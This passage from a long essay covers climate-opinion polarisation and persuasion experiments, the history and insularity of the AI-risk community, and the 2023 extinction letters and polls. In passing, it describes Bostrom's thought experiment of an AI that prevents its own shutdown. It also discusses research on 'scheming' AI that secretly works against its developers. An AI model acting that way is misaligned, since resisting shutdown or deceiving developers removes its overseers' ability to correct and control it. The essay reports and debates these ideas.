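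They also disagree with many climate campaigners about the role of industry. In The Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, Merkley and Stecula argue that there is "relatively little evidence" that the industry's misinformation reached the public directly or influenced it much. The IPCC's 2022 assessment, quoted in *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, takes a harsher view, saying that "vested economic and political interests have organized and financed misinformation" in the United States. But an industry can also influence voters indirectly, by persuading, funding or frightening the politicians they already trust. Polls would then show voters following party leaders, as both research teams found, and the industry would still bear much of the responsibility.

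### Party cues or deeper values

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argued instead that people judge evidence partly by whether it suits their group's values, a habit psychologists call motivated reasoning. One person's opinion has no effect on the climate, but a person can lose friends by disagreeing with their group. People who value individual freedom and established authority therefore have a reason to doubt a problem that seems to call for regulation.

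In 2012 Kahan and colleagues studied 1,540 American adults to test whether doubt about climate change came from ignorance. People who scored well on science and maths questions were more divided than those who scored poorly, with each side holding the view that matched its values. This is strong evidence against the idea that more scientific education would close the gap. But it doesn't rule out that people take cues from their party, because those who know more science also tend to follow politics more closely and so hear more of what their leaders think.

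Conservative Americans are also more likely to doubt evolution, which helps separate the two explanations. In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Tesler (2017) found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of whether a conservative doubted climate change, but made no difference to doubts about evolution. Politicians argue about the climate constantly and rarely mention evolution. If values were enough to produce doubt about climate change, conservatives who ignored the news should have been about as doubtful as those who followed it. Tesler also found that opinion on climate change varied with the amount of political rhetoric over time, between countries and in an experiment.

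The history also favours the explanation based on cues. Conservative values didn't change much between 1997 and 2008, yet the party gap grew from almost nothing to about 35 points. Values probably explain why conservatives were so receptive to the cues. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay showed this in a 2014 experiment in which Republicans read about the same predicted rise in temperature with one of two remedies. When the remedy was government regulation, 22% accepted the prediction, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market. Sagan's disarmament proposal may have reduced acceptance of the nuclear winter theory in the same way.

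The partisan gap is now hard to close. In *Can the partisan divide in climate change attitudes be bridged?*, Rode and Ditto (2021) cite a pooled analysis in which party and ideology were two of the biggest predictors of whether someone played down climate change. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) adds that voters who follow signals from their party and its favoured media may do so mechanically, without much regard for accuracy.

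### Do frightening messages work?

Many campaigners have worried that apocalyptic warnings put people off, and they often cite two small experiments by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, published in 2011. In the first, 97 students at the University of California, Berkeley, read a news article that opened with facts from the IPCC. Half read a version that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and the rest read one that ended with possible solutions. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, the apocalyptic ending made students more sceptical about global warming, especially those who believed that the world is basically just. In the second, 45 volunteers watched a video of children in danger. The researchers had first nudged some of them towards a belief in a just world by having them unscramble sentences about justice,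 and these volunteers became more sceptical and less willing to change how they lived.

The samples were too small to support the conclusions people have drawn from them. With 97 people in two groups, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if its *d* is about 0.57 or more, which is far larger than the effect of most messages. In 2021, Feinberg, Willer and two colleagues called the original studies "underpowered" in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* and proposed to repeat them with 6,860 people.

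A much larger experiment found that the same frightening message helped on one measure and hurt on others. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested eleven approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" account of the consequences of climate change. A control group read a passage from a literary text. Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as a carbon tax, and said whether they would share a climate fact on social media. Finally, they could complete up to eight pages of a tedious number-checking task, and the researchers paid for one tree for each page.

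The gloomy message increased willingness to share by 12.1 percentage points, the largest effect in the experiment. But it lowered support for climate policy among people whose initial belief in climate change was low or moderate, and people who saw it planted fewer trees. A campaign that chose its message by how widely people shared it would therefore have picked this one and lost some support among the people it still had to convince.

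The tree result needs some caution because the messages that reduced planting also took longest to get through, and people who have just spent several minutes on a survey may be unwilling to give it more time. After Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for this, some of the negative effects remained, and five other messages appeared to increase planting. The drop was also modest, with 53.1% of the control group finishing all eight pages, compared with 50.7% of the whole sample.

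The effects on opinion were small too. Making climate change feel closer in time and place raised belief by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, more than any other approach. Writing a letter for a child to read in the future raised policy support by 2.6 points, and it worked on almost everyone except the most committed sceptics. The average participant already scored 85.7 on belief, which left little room for it to rise. That average is weak evidence about whole populations, since most participants came from online panels or were people the researchers could easily reach.

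Reading about climate change can shift sceptics' views a little. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, 935 climate sceptics read either one of 60 newspaper articles about climate change or an unrelated article. Those who read about climate change saw the problem as 0.23 standard deviations more urgent, which would put the average reader above about 59% of the comparison group. On a combined measure that also covered policy support, action and donations, the effect was only 0.07 standard deviations.

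A more alarming version of the expert view also seems to add little. In an experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries, learning that nearly all climate scientists agree humans are causing the warming corrected many misperceptions (*d* = 0.47). It strengthened people's own belief in climate change far less (*d* = 0.06 to 0.10) and did not directly raise support for public action. Telling people that scientists also agree the situation is a crisis had no additional benefit.

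### Conservative values and conservative messengers

If Republicans reject climate messages because the messages appeal to Democrats' values, one remedy is to appeal to conservative values instead. Environmental campaigns usually emphasize harm and fairness. In 2013 Feinberg and Willer tested a message about purity, a value that matters more to many conservatives, using text and pictures about contaminated water and forests full of rubbish. In their experiment the purity message brought conservatives' environmental attitudes close to those of liberals.

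Larger tests have found smaller effects. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) first repeated earlier experiments on three well-known strategies and found only limited evidence that they worked. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans, using a design they had agreed with the journal before collecting the data. Six of the messages changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points. Democrats and Republicans responded similarly, which counts against the theory that each group needs its own message. No message increased donations to environmental groups.

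The message about scientific agreement raised belief that the world has warmed more than any other message did. According to an online summary of *A registered report megastudy*, it raised that belief by about 3.1 points, roughly a seventh of the gap between the parties, but reduced donations by nearly 4 points. The summary puts the purity message's effect on concern at about 2.5 points. In Reinhart and Pobis (2026), *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides*, Voelkel compares such messages to physical therapy because one session doesn't fix anything permanently. Willer told Reinhart and Pobis he would be "totally fine" if psychology turned out to matter less than other ways of fighting climate change.

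Results were better when researchers gave people something to do and a reason to think it would work. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 approaches on 31,324 Americans. Many of the approaches asked people to write about their own views or experience. The most consistently effective one described successful climate campaigns and the happiness people can get from joining in. It increased public advocacy, such as signing up for newsletters and promising to attend marches, by 10 percentage points, and political advocacy by 6. Follow-up work suggested it worked mainly by persuading people that acting together can make a difference. This fits earlier evidence on nuclear war, where viewers of *The Day After* said they were more ready to act but felt less able to change anything.

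The purity message did well here too. It raised financial advocacy by 6 points, had positive effects among Republicans, and, unlike anything in Voelkel's experiment, increased real donations. An appeal to patriotism was the most effective at getting people to write to a member of Congress. It raised the odds of writing a letter by 27%, which means roughly 47% of people wrote one, compared with 41% in the control group. Goldwert and colleagues delivered the letters, so these people had done more than answer a survey question. The results probably differ from Voelkel's partly because the writing exercises demand more thought than a short text. Donations and letters were exploratory measures, though, and the researchers picked the best of 17 approaches, so the true effects may be somewhat smaller.

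Changing the messenger is a separate remedy and is harder to test. Good Morning America's *Tailoring climate change messaging for conservatives could shift understanding of crisis* describes a month-long advertising campaign that Matthew Goldberg and colleagues ran in two competitive congressional districts, one in Missouri and one in Georgia. Their online videos featured speakers whom conservatives might trust, including a retired Air Force general, an evangelical climate scientist and Inglis. The team surveyed 1,600 residents before and after the campaign. According to *Tailored messaging increases understanding of climate change* (2021), Republicans' understanding of the dangers rose by several percentage points, and many more accepted that humans were responsible.

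This is better evidence than a laboratory result in one respect, because people came across the videos in ordinary life and could ignore them. But Republicans made up only part of the 1,600, and a shift of several points in a subgroup is fairly close to what chance could produce. The videos also combined conservative speakers with conservative arguments, so the test can't separate their effects. Goldberg and colleagues caution that changes in belief don't always lead to changes in behaviour or support for policy. In Goldwert's experiment, a text about leaders of both parties celebrating climate legislation did not rank first on any outcome. One text is a weak substitute for years of hearing the same thing from your own party, and the Danish experience with welfare cuts suggests that a real change of position by party leaders can have a much larger effect.

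### What depends on the climate

The opposition to climate policy came from some of the largest companies in the world, whose main product caused the problem. From the start, they had workers, shareholders and whole regions on their side, as well as long-standing ties to one party. A newer risk may lack such an opponent, or may acquire one later. Warnings from scientists therefore do not inevitably divide the parties. But the parties took only about ten years to divide over the climate, even though both had started out sympathetic, so early agreement is poor protection against a later split.

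Damage from climate change also builds up over decades, and any single heatwave could have happened without it. That may be why extreme weather had no detectable effect on Brulle and colleagues' national index. Their result is weak evidence of how people would respond to a sudden accident with one obvious cause, like an oil spill.

The message that climate scientists agree works, to the extent that it does, because they do agree. Advocates could not honestly use the same message about AI, because experts still dispute how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Climate scientists also have a century and a half of temperature records to point to. People warning about an AI catastrophe have no such record because they are warning about something that has never happened, much as Sagan was when he warned about nuclear winter in 1983.

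The findings about persuasion should carry over to AI risk more easily, since they don't depend on anything specific to carbon dioxide. A short message will probably shift people's answers by a few points and their actions by less, and the message they share most may not be the one that changes their minds. Expertise is also not a good guide to which message will work. When academics tried to forecast the American results of the 63-country experiment, they did better than the public on belief and policy support. On tree planting, neither group forecast better than a simple rule, such as assuming that no message would have any effect.

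## AI risk within its founding community, 2000 to 2022

The people who first worried about AI mostly kept away from the public, unlike Sagan and Hansen. For about twenty years they wrote largely for each other and tried to win over researchers, donors and officials.

### Where the worry took shape

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the field's oldest organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with Brian and Sabine Atkins. They wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, and assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what he called "Friendly AI", according to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) by Malo Bourgon, the institute's chief executive. Researchers now call the problem alignment, meaning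 how to get an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to.

From about 2006 to 2012 the institute concentrated on gathering people. It ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and Yudkowsky's essays on how to reason became the core of LessWrong, a web forum that opened in 2009. Many prominent researchers say that his writing on existential risk and his very long Harry Potter fan fiction helped draw them into the field, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a 2025 article in the AI news site Transformer. After the 2012 summit the institute sold the conference and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). From 2013 it put less effort into public outreach and more into mathematics, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

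Effective altruists supplied money and recruits. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, has put AI or existential risk at the top of its list of the world's most pressing problems since 2016, according to *Effective Altruism and the Strategic Ambiguity of 'Doing Good'* (2023). The biggest donor was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

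Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the worry some academic standing. In 2003 he popularized the thought experiment of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. If capable enough, such a machine would stop anyone from switching it off, because it could not make paperclips while off. It would eventually use up everything within reach, including people, without malice. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) developed the argument at length and became a New York Times bestseller.

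In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many leading AI researchers signed it. The letter mentioned "pitfalls" but not extinction, which probably made it easier for cautious academics to sign. Musk gave $10 million for research grants. In 2016 Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, opened a centre at Berkeley to work on the problem.

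### Words and arguments that put people off

Members of the founding community talked about "x-risk", short for existential risk, which covers extinction and anything else that would permanently destroy humanity's potential. They asked each other for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to such a catastrophe. They called work that made AI more powerful "capabilities" and work meant to make it less dangerous "safety".

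People in the community also estimated quantities nobody had measured and multiplied them. For example, with eight billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, not counting anyone not yet born. This was an ordinary way within the community to compare AI research with, say, malaria nets, but many outsiders found it peculiar to weigh a guess about the future against children who were already ill.

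Some insiders thought the arguments were too long and too abstract. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what mistakes their field had made. Nine said it had relied too much on theoretical arguments, particularly Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's. One of them, Alex Turner, said people underestimate how hard it is to get a long argument right, because every step has to hold. An argument with ten independent steps, each 90% likely to be right, has only a 35% chance of being right throughout. Evan Hubinger defended the older work, saying that researchers then had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on.

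McLean's counts show that insiders made these criticisms, but not how common the criticisms were. He chose the experts partly for variety and partly because he could reach them. Many of them criticized MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available.

Academics outside the community could be blunter. Naomi Saphra, an AI researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that they felt the kind of suspicion you feel toward someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

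Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues offer a more careful version of that suspicion in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of producing knowledge and deciding what counts as knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues studied four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They describe an imaginary computer science student who reads *Superintelligence* in a student club, finds the forums and chooses a career in AI risk. The student then joins a company that builds language models and spends evenings reading safety research on the same forums. The community supplies the student's friends, career plan and reading, and also teaches the student how to judge that reading.

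Ahmed and colleagues argue that outsiders need to understand this culture to evaluate the community's claims, because its moral convictions have become hard to separate from its claims to knowledge. This explains how a belief could spread without much outside scrutiny. It isn't evidence that the belief is false, since doctors and economists also train their own recruits and judge each other's work. But Katz's warning about friends who agree still applies, because some of those who disagreed may have left.

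### Why they kept away from the public

In May 2017, the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's local groups, explained its distrust of mass media in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*. Fidelity means how much of an idea's detail survives as it spreads from person to person. A newspaper article has to drop most of the qualifications, and its readers can't ask questions. The Centre's *Models of Community Building* therefore favours meetings in person, local groups and detailed research. It also recommends making people more inclined toward the ideas, since awareness alone is not enough.

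Van den Ban's study gives this policy some support, since personal contacts mattered most when farmers made up their minds. But personal contact reaches few people, and the rest may hear about the subject from someone outside the movement. In a later post, *Revisiting EA's media policy*, a member of the movement complained that effective altruists had adopted these habits too quickly, without discussing the trade-offs.

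A second reason was fear of starting a race. Anyone who warns that AI may soon be powerful enough to take over the world also suggests that it may soon be worth a lot of money. Ajeya Cotra, one of the experts McLean interviewed, said that MIRI and others kept research secret partly for this reason, though she thought they had overdone it. The fear was reasonable, since *Superintelligence* partly motivated the founding of OpenAI in 2015, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an April 2026 critique of the community. But OpenAI's founders were wealthy technologists and AI researchers, the sort of people the community was trying to persuade, so the danger of a race was a better reason to be careful with investors than to avoid talking to voters.

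The fear that one party would adopt AI risk as a cause and the other would turn against it is easier to document in later accounts than in writing from the period. Cathy Rogers, who studies protest movements for the research group Social Change Lab, discusses it in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025). She thinks some specialists are simply rude about the public, but that others who fear polarisation have a slightly better case. The history of climate change in the United States supports their fear.

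Friendship and habit also discouraged people from trying to slow AI down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022), Grace listed the reasons people around her gave for not even trying. Some said that an American slowdown would hand the lead to other countries, or that criticism would hold back only the most careful companies. Others said it would betray AI researchers, who were friends of the safety community and might stop listening. Many also thought persuading the public was hopeless, because even professors were hard to convince. *An open letter to EA and AI safety on decelerating AI* likewise complained that people who called for a slowdown seemed to be written off as "fringe" or "radical".

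Grace found most of these reasons weak. She argued that countries often hold back valuable technologies over safety or ethical concerns, citing human cloning and nuclear energy. She answered the charge of betrayal by saying that AI researchers "do not have a moral right to endanger the world". She also saw an odd double standard in people who had spent fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence but dismissed international coordination as too ambitious.

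She also hadn't found the public hard to convince. A makeup artist ranted to her at length about the dangers of AI, and a driver in Santiago agreed with her enthusiastically. She said she was not very confident about these anecdotes, but the people who called the public unpersuadable don't seem to have had better evidence.

### What quiet persuasion achieved

By 2022 the worry had become fairly respectable among AI researchers. Grace cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5 to 10%. Only about a sixth of the invited researchers responded, and some of them may have reached that view independently of LessWrong. Still, people could now work on safety at the leading companies. Safety researchers there won substantial computing power for alignment work, according to Transformer.

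The policy results came just after this period. Transformer credits the insider approach with contributing to President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, Britain's AI Security Institute, and parts of the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was probably a large part of why officials became interested. But the founding community had people and proposals ready when officials wanted advice, and Ahmed and colleagues report that policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic turned to it for solutions. The community's jargon had reached the Senate too. Bourgon attended a forum there in 2023 that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking the guests for their p(doom).

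These gains were fragile. President Trump rescinded Biden's order, and by late 2025 the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay its law. Officials did not have to face a popular movement when they reversed course, though one might not have saved either policy.

Quiet persuasion also helped create the companies that now compete to build the most powerful systems. Concern about safety played some part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and five of the people McLean interviewed thought it was probably bad that the three companies existed. One of the five, Daniel Filan, compared it to people worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies. Other companies might have built similar systems a few years later, so nobody can say how much difference their founding made.

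### Who was missing

Eight of McLean's 17 experts called the field too insular. The evidence that its membership was narrow is mostly descriptive. Transformer reported that a protest in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. It also reported that women are scarce in the field, especially in technical jobs. The protest is weak evidence about the whole founding community because it was a single crowd that gathered years after 2022.

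Surveys of the public give some indirect support. Rethink Priorities, a research group with close ties to effective altruism, surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025. Men were two to three times as likely as women to know what effective altruism was. Among people who had attended university, those from a set of elite institutions were more likely to know than the rest. These results describe people who know of the movement rather than its members, but movements recruit from the people who know of them.

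The way people joined the community probably kept it narrow. Alex Altair, an independent researcher choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew, because he would have to vet a stranger. To join the Alignment Forum, the more selective offshoot of LessWrong, researchers had to earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment for a living was not enough. Holly Elmore, who founded the US branch of the protest group PauseAI, suspected that some of this was deliberate and that rationalists wanted to keep out people they thought were stupid.

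The community also had few ties to organisations that could have spread its message. McLean describes complaints that it was insular and neglected academics, social scientists and people who work on AI ethics, meaning the harms AI already does, such as racial and sexual bias. The complaints don't mention unions or churches, which suggests that even the critics had hardly considered them. In 2025, Transformer found little connection between researchers writing about superintelligence, Hollywood writers who had gone on strike over AI, and residents protesting against data centres. Nobody can measure what alliances with unions or churches would have achieved, but these groups have members who already trust their leaders.

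The quarrel with AI ethics is better documented, and it probably also lost the community allies among civil rights groups, which care about many of the same harms as AI ethicists. Two of McLean's experts said safety researchers had dismissed these harms because extinction seemed infinitely more important. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research group FAR.AI, thought this was a mistake because both camps wanted independent audits and wanted companies to test systems before release. On the other side, Lazar and Nelson noted in *AI safety on whose terms?* that the major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting their "trust and safety" work.

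A community that talks mostly to itself also doesn't learn how it sounds to outsiders. Two of the experts said that terms like "x-risk" put newcomers off and made the field seem like a cult. Akshyae Singh, who trains online creators to talk about AI risk, told Transformer that people outside Washington and Silicon Valley usually responded, "Who are you guys?"

The community also seems to have underestimated the public's willingness to listen. Bourgon writes that in 2023 the public and policymakers were more receptive to arguments about extinction than MIRI had expected, and that their responses were "pretty reasonable". This is fairly good evidence that it did, because MIRI had spent years addressing technical audiences. It doesn't show that the public would have been as receptive before ChatGPT.

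### Money, companies and FTX

A few donors funded most of the field. Coefficient Giving alone put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI between January 2024 and late 2025, according to Transformer. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, which gave the site a reason to soften its criticism. Funders, safety researchers and company staff in the San Francisco Bay Area often shared offices and friends, and sometimes homes. Transformer's sources thought people generally handled these conflicts of interest in good faith, but the site concluded that such close ties can let a few ideas dominate the field.

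It gives the example of research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its developers. Another group of researchers warned that most papers reporting such behaviour came from a small, tight-knit set of authors who already expected advanced AI soon. They compared the work to attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language, in which researchers read too much into what the animals did. The critics took the risk of scheming seriously and wanted better evidence for it.

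Dependence on the companies was harder to avoid, because they had the best models and paid the highest salaries. Three of McLean's experts thought the field was too close to the companies. Employees also accepted limits on what they could say about their employer, in some cases for life. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff scrutinised draft papers, and that most of their comments concerned appearances rather than accuracy.

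In an August 2022 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers to imagine Exxon and Greenpeace as two wings of one "fossil fuel community" that went to the same parties, as an analogy for AI developers and AI safety advocates (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022). *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply to the essay, argues that the two AI groups were also close because both hoped for a technological utopia and thought AI was the best way to reach it.

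The danger of relying on a few donors became obvious in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Early that year its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had launched the Future Fund, which made large grants to effective altruist causes, including AI safety. Ahmed and colleagues think this money helped push the community's ideas into the mainstream. The fund closed, and a year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Because he had been one of effective altruism's best-known supporters, critics could now associate the whole movement with him.

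### How many people noticed

The defenders' best reply is that most Americans had never heard of effective altruism, so its bad reputation could hardly have put them off. In a 2025 survey by Rethink Priorities, 12% said they had heard of it, but 8% also said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up. When asked to explain effective altruism in their own words, only 1 to 2% showed even a loose understanding of it. No more people said they had heard of Bostrom than of an invented person, while 20% said they had heard of Bankman-Fried.

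The scandal didn't make the movement famous either. The Nonlinear Library, a podcast that reads out forum posts, carried the results of an October 2023 survey taken in the first week of Bankman-Fried's trial. About 3% of respondents passed a basic check of whether they had heard of the movement, and about 1% passed a stricter one. The results were roughly the same in May 2022, before FTX collapsed. With numbers this small, a survey could easily miss a rise of about a percentage point.

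Among those who knew the movement, 65 to 70% viewed it positively and 20 to 28% negatively. Those who had also heard of FTX rated the movement lower, averaging 4.4 compared with 5.6 among people who passed the stricter check. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but 1% of 5,600 is only 56 people, so the comparison is probably based on several dozen answers. People who know about FTX may also follow business news more closely and have other reasons for disliking effective altruists.

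So the direct damage among ordinary voters was probably small. The surveys can't show the damage among officials, journalists and executives, for which the evidence is mostly anecdotal. A former Biden official told Politico, in remarks repeated by Transformer, that Silicon Valley distrusted effective altruists for wanting too much regulation, while in Washington "on the left they think EAs are the devil". Distrust in these groups matters more than the small numbers suggest, because voters take cues from them. A politician who distrusts the movement can tell followers, even those who have never heard of effective altruism, that billionaires are paying for the warnings about AI.

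### Later judgements

Some insularity is hard to avoid. Specialists in any field use shorthand, and one of McLean's experts who complained about jargon admitted that it saves explaining the same idea repeatedly. Early publicity can also go wrong, as Sagan's did. Before ChatGPT, most people had never used an AI system that could hold a conversation, so a campaign in 2015 might have won some headlines and then been forgotten. Even with news coverage, most people probably wouldn't have found AI catastrophe relevant enough to make it a priority.

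A 2026 critique in Transformer is much harsher. It argues that the community excluded the public by design and left a vacuum that industry lobbyists, populist politicians and violent individuals filled. Part of this is doubtful, because companies with billions of dollars at stake would have hired lobbyists anyway, and people who object to a data centre near their homes would have been angry whether or not the founding community had spoken up. The article also concedes that no hard numbers show that a broader movement would make AI regulation easier to pass.

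Anton Leicht, an AI policy commentator interviewed by Transformer, still opposes a popular movement. He thinks the community's best assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run campaign could ruin both. He also thinks a coalition built around child safety and data centres might drop extinction from its demands. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, answers that Congress will pass AI laws in any case, and that organised groups of voters will shape them. He says legislators will leave out AI safety advocates' concerns if the advocates stay out of politics. Leicht is probably right that a coalition would change the message, but McCoy's point is hard to answer, because expert credibility didn't protect Biden's order.

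MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named broad public communication and policy change as the organization's new top priority, eleven years after it had cut back on outreach. MIRI had become less hopeful that researchers would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to stop. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, its president, Nate Soares, urges people who work in AI policy to state their fears openly too. He argues that listeners notice embarrassment and are more likely to take a warning seriously from someone who isn't ashamed of it.

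In a note to Bourgon's update, one colleague at MIRI disagreed with the new strategy, arguing that the institute's strength was still research and that it would do better to convince government science advisers and decision makers at the AI companies than to address the public with philosophical arguments.

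## The open letters of 2023 and the first polls

Within six months of ChatGPT's release, two open letters and a resignation had put human extinction in the headlines. Non-profits with roots in the founding community organised both letters. That community had mostly avoided publicity for the previous two decades.

### Two letters and a resignation

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 1,000 people in technology soon signed it, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, but no major company paused. The letter cited "profound risks to society and humanity" and mixed the everyday-harm and extinction frames, mentioning propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control.

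At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. His work on neural networks underlies today's systems. He was harder to dismiss than someone who had warned about AI for years, because he had made his name outside the founding community and had given up a job to criticise a technology he had helped create.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement called for no particular policy, so company heads could sign it without promising to stop anything. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded within days, saying he wanted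 people "to be reassured that the government is looking very carefully at this". In November he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

### What the first polls found

On 3 April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults from its opt-in panel how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". It found that 19% were very concerned, 27% were somewhat concerned, and 40% were not very or not at all concerned. The rest were unsure.

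In YouGov's first poll, people answered the question about extinction just after one about the pause letter that quoted its warning of "profound risks", which might have alarmed them. A few days later, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens. This time it asked about extinction before mentioning the pause, listed AI among nine possible causes, and let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity. The total was again 46%, so the earlier questions probably made little difference.

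The second poll also shows how easily naming a specific threat can increase concern. YouGov first asked about the end of the human race without naming a cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the survey, 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would end the human race. Anyone worried about nuclear weapons ending humanity should also be worried about humanity ending, so naming a cause evidently made people more concerned. This probably raised the figure for AI too. AI ranked fifth of the nine causes, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change, and just ahead of an act of God.

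Rethink Priorities thought the word "concerned" mixed up belief and worry. In April it surveyed 2,444 US adults through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and asked about the two separately. It estimated that 9% of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. In their daily lives, 72% worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all. Asked to choose the most likely cause of extinction from a short list, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI.

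Support for restrictions was much more common than worry. Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% supported a pause on some AI research and 25% opposed it, while 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Only 31% expected AI to do more harm than good, while 48% expected more good than harm.

YouGov also tested whether support depended on how the pause was described. It randomly assigned people to a plain question, one that mentioned the letter and the fears it raised, or one that also included the critics' reply. Support was 57%, 61% and 60%, respectively. With about 333 people in each group, a gap of less than about 7.5 points could be due to chance, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

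Other questions produced higher numbers. *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat* (Meyer, 2023), an article in Fortune magazine, reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% thought AI could threaten humanity and 22% disagreed. It is easier to agree that something *could* be a threat than to pick it as the most likely way for everyone to die. Campaigners and sceptics could each truthfully cite the figure that suited them, 61% or 4%.

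On 2 and 3 June, just after the one-sentence statement came out, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 US adults about it. An estimated 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. Respondents also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26%, but the median was 15% and the most common answer was around 1%. A minority with very high estimates pulled the average up, so it overstates the risk that the typical American saw.

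All these surveys used opt-in samples, except possibly the Reuters/Ipsos one. Rethink Priorities adjusted its results for age, education, party and several other characteristics, which reduces the bias of an opt-in sample but can't eliminate it.

Like MIRI, 80,000 Hours had expected less public concern. It shared the YouGov results with its newsletter readers in *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023).

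### Little difference between the parties

In 2023, concern about extinction did not depend much on politics. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, though liberals have since become much more concerned. In an August survey of registered voters, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten humanity's existence, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a news item from a Florida radio station.

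Opinion on remedies already varied more by party. Rethink Priorities found no clear party difference over the pause, but Democrats favoured a federal regulator more than Republicans did. In the poll question, researchers would pause their own work, whereas the regulator would be part of the government. Campbell and Kay's climate experiment had found a similar aversion to regulation among Republicans.

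### How much the letters changed

Much of the concern predated the letters. A Monmouth University poll in January 2023 found that 55% of Americans were very or somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, up from 44% in 2015. The poll came two months after ChatGPT's release but two months before the pause letter.

Since 2016, YouGov (2023) has asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing robots or AI was 5% in 2016 and 7% in February 2022, then jumped to 17% in 2023, just after the May statement. No other cause rose over those 15 months. Events in that period seem to have caused the increase, but they included ChatGPT's release, Hinton's resignation and both letters, so the poll can't show how much each contributed. When asked what first came to mind about AI, only 17% of Britons mentioned its apocalyptic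 potential, while 52% mentioned everyday matters such as its effect on jobs and society.

Rethink Priorities surveyed Americans in April and June and found that their daily worry about AI rose only slightly, if at all. A randomly chosen American in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than one chosen in April. Hinton's departure and the May statement both came between the surveys, but the June survey followed the statement so closely that many people might not yet have heard of it.

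### Why some people disagreed

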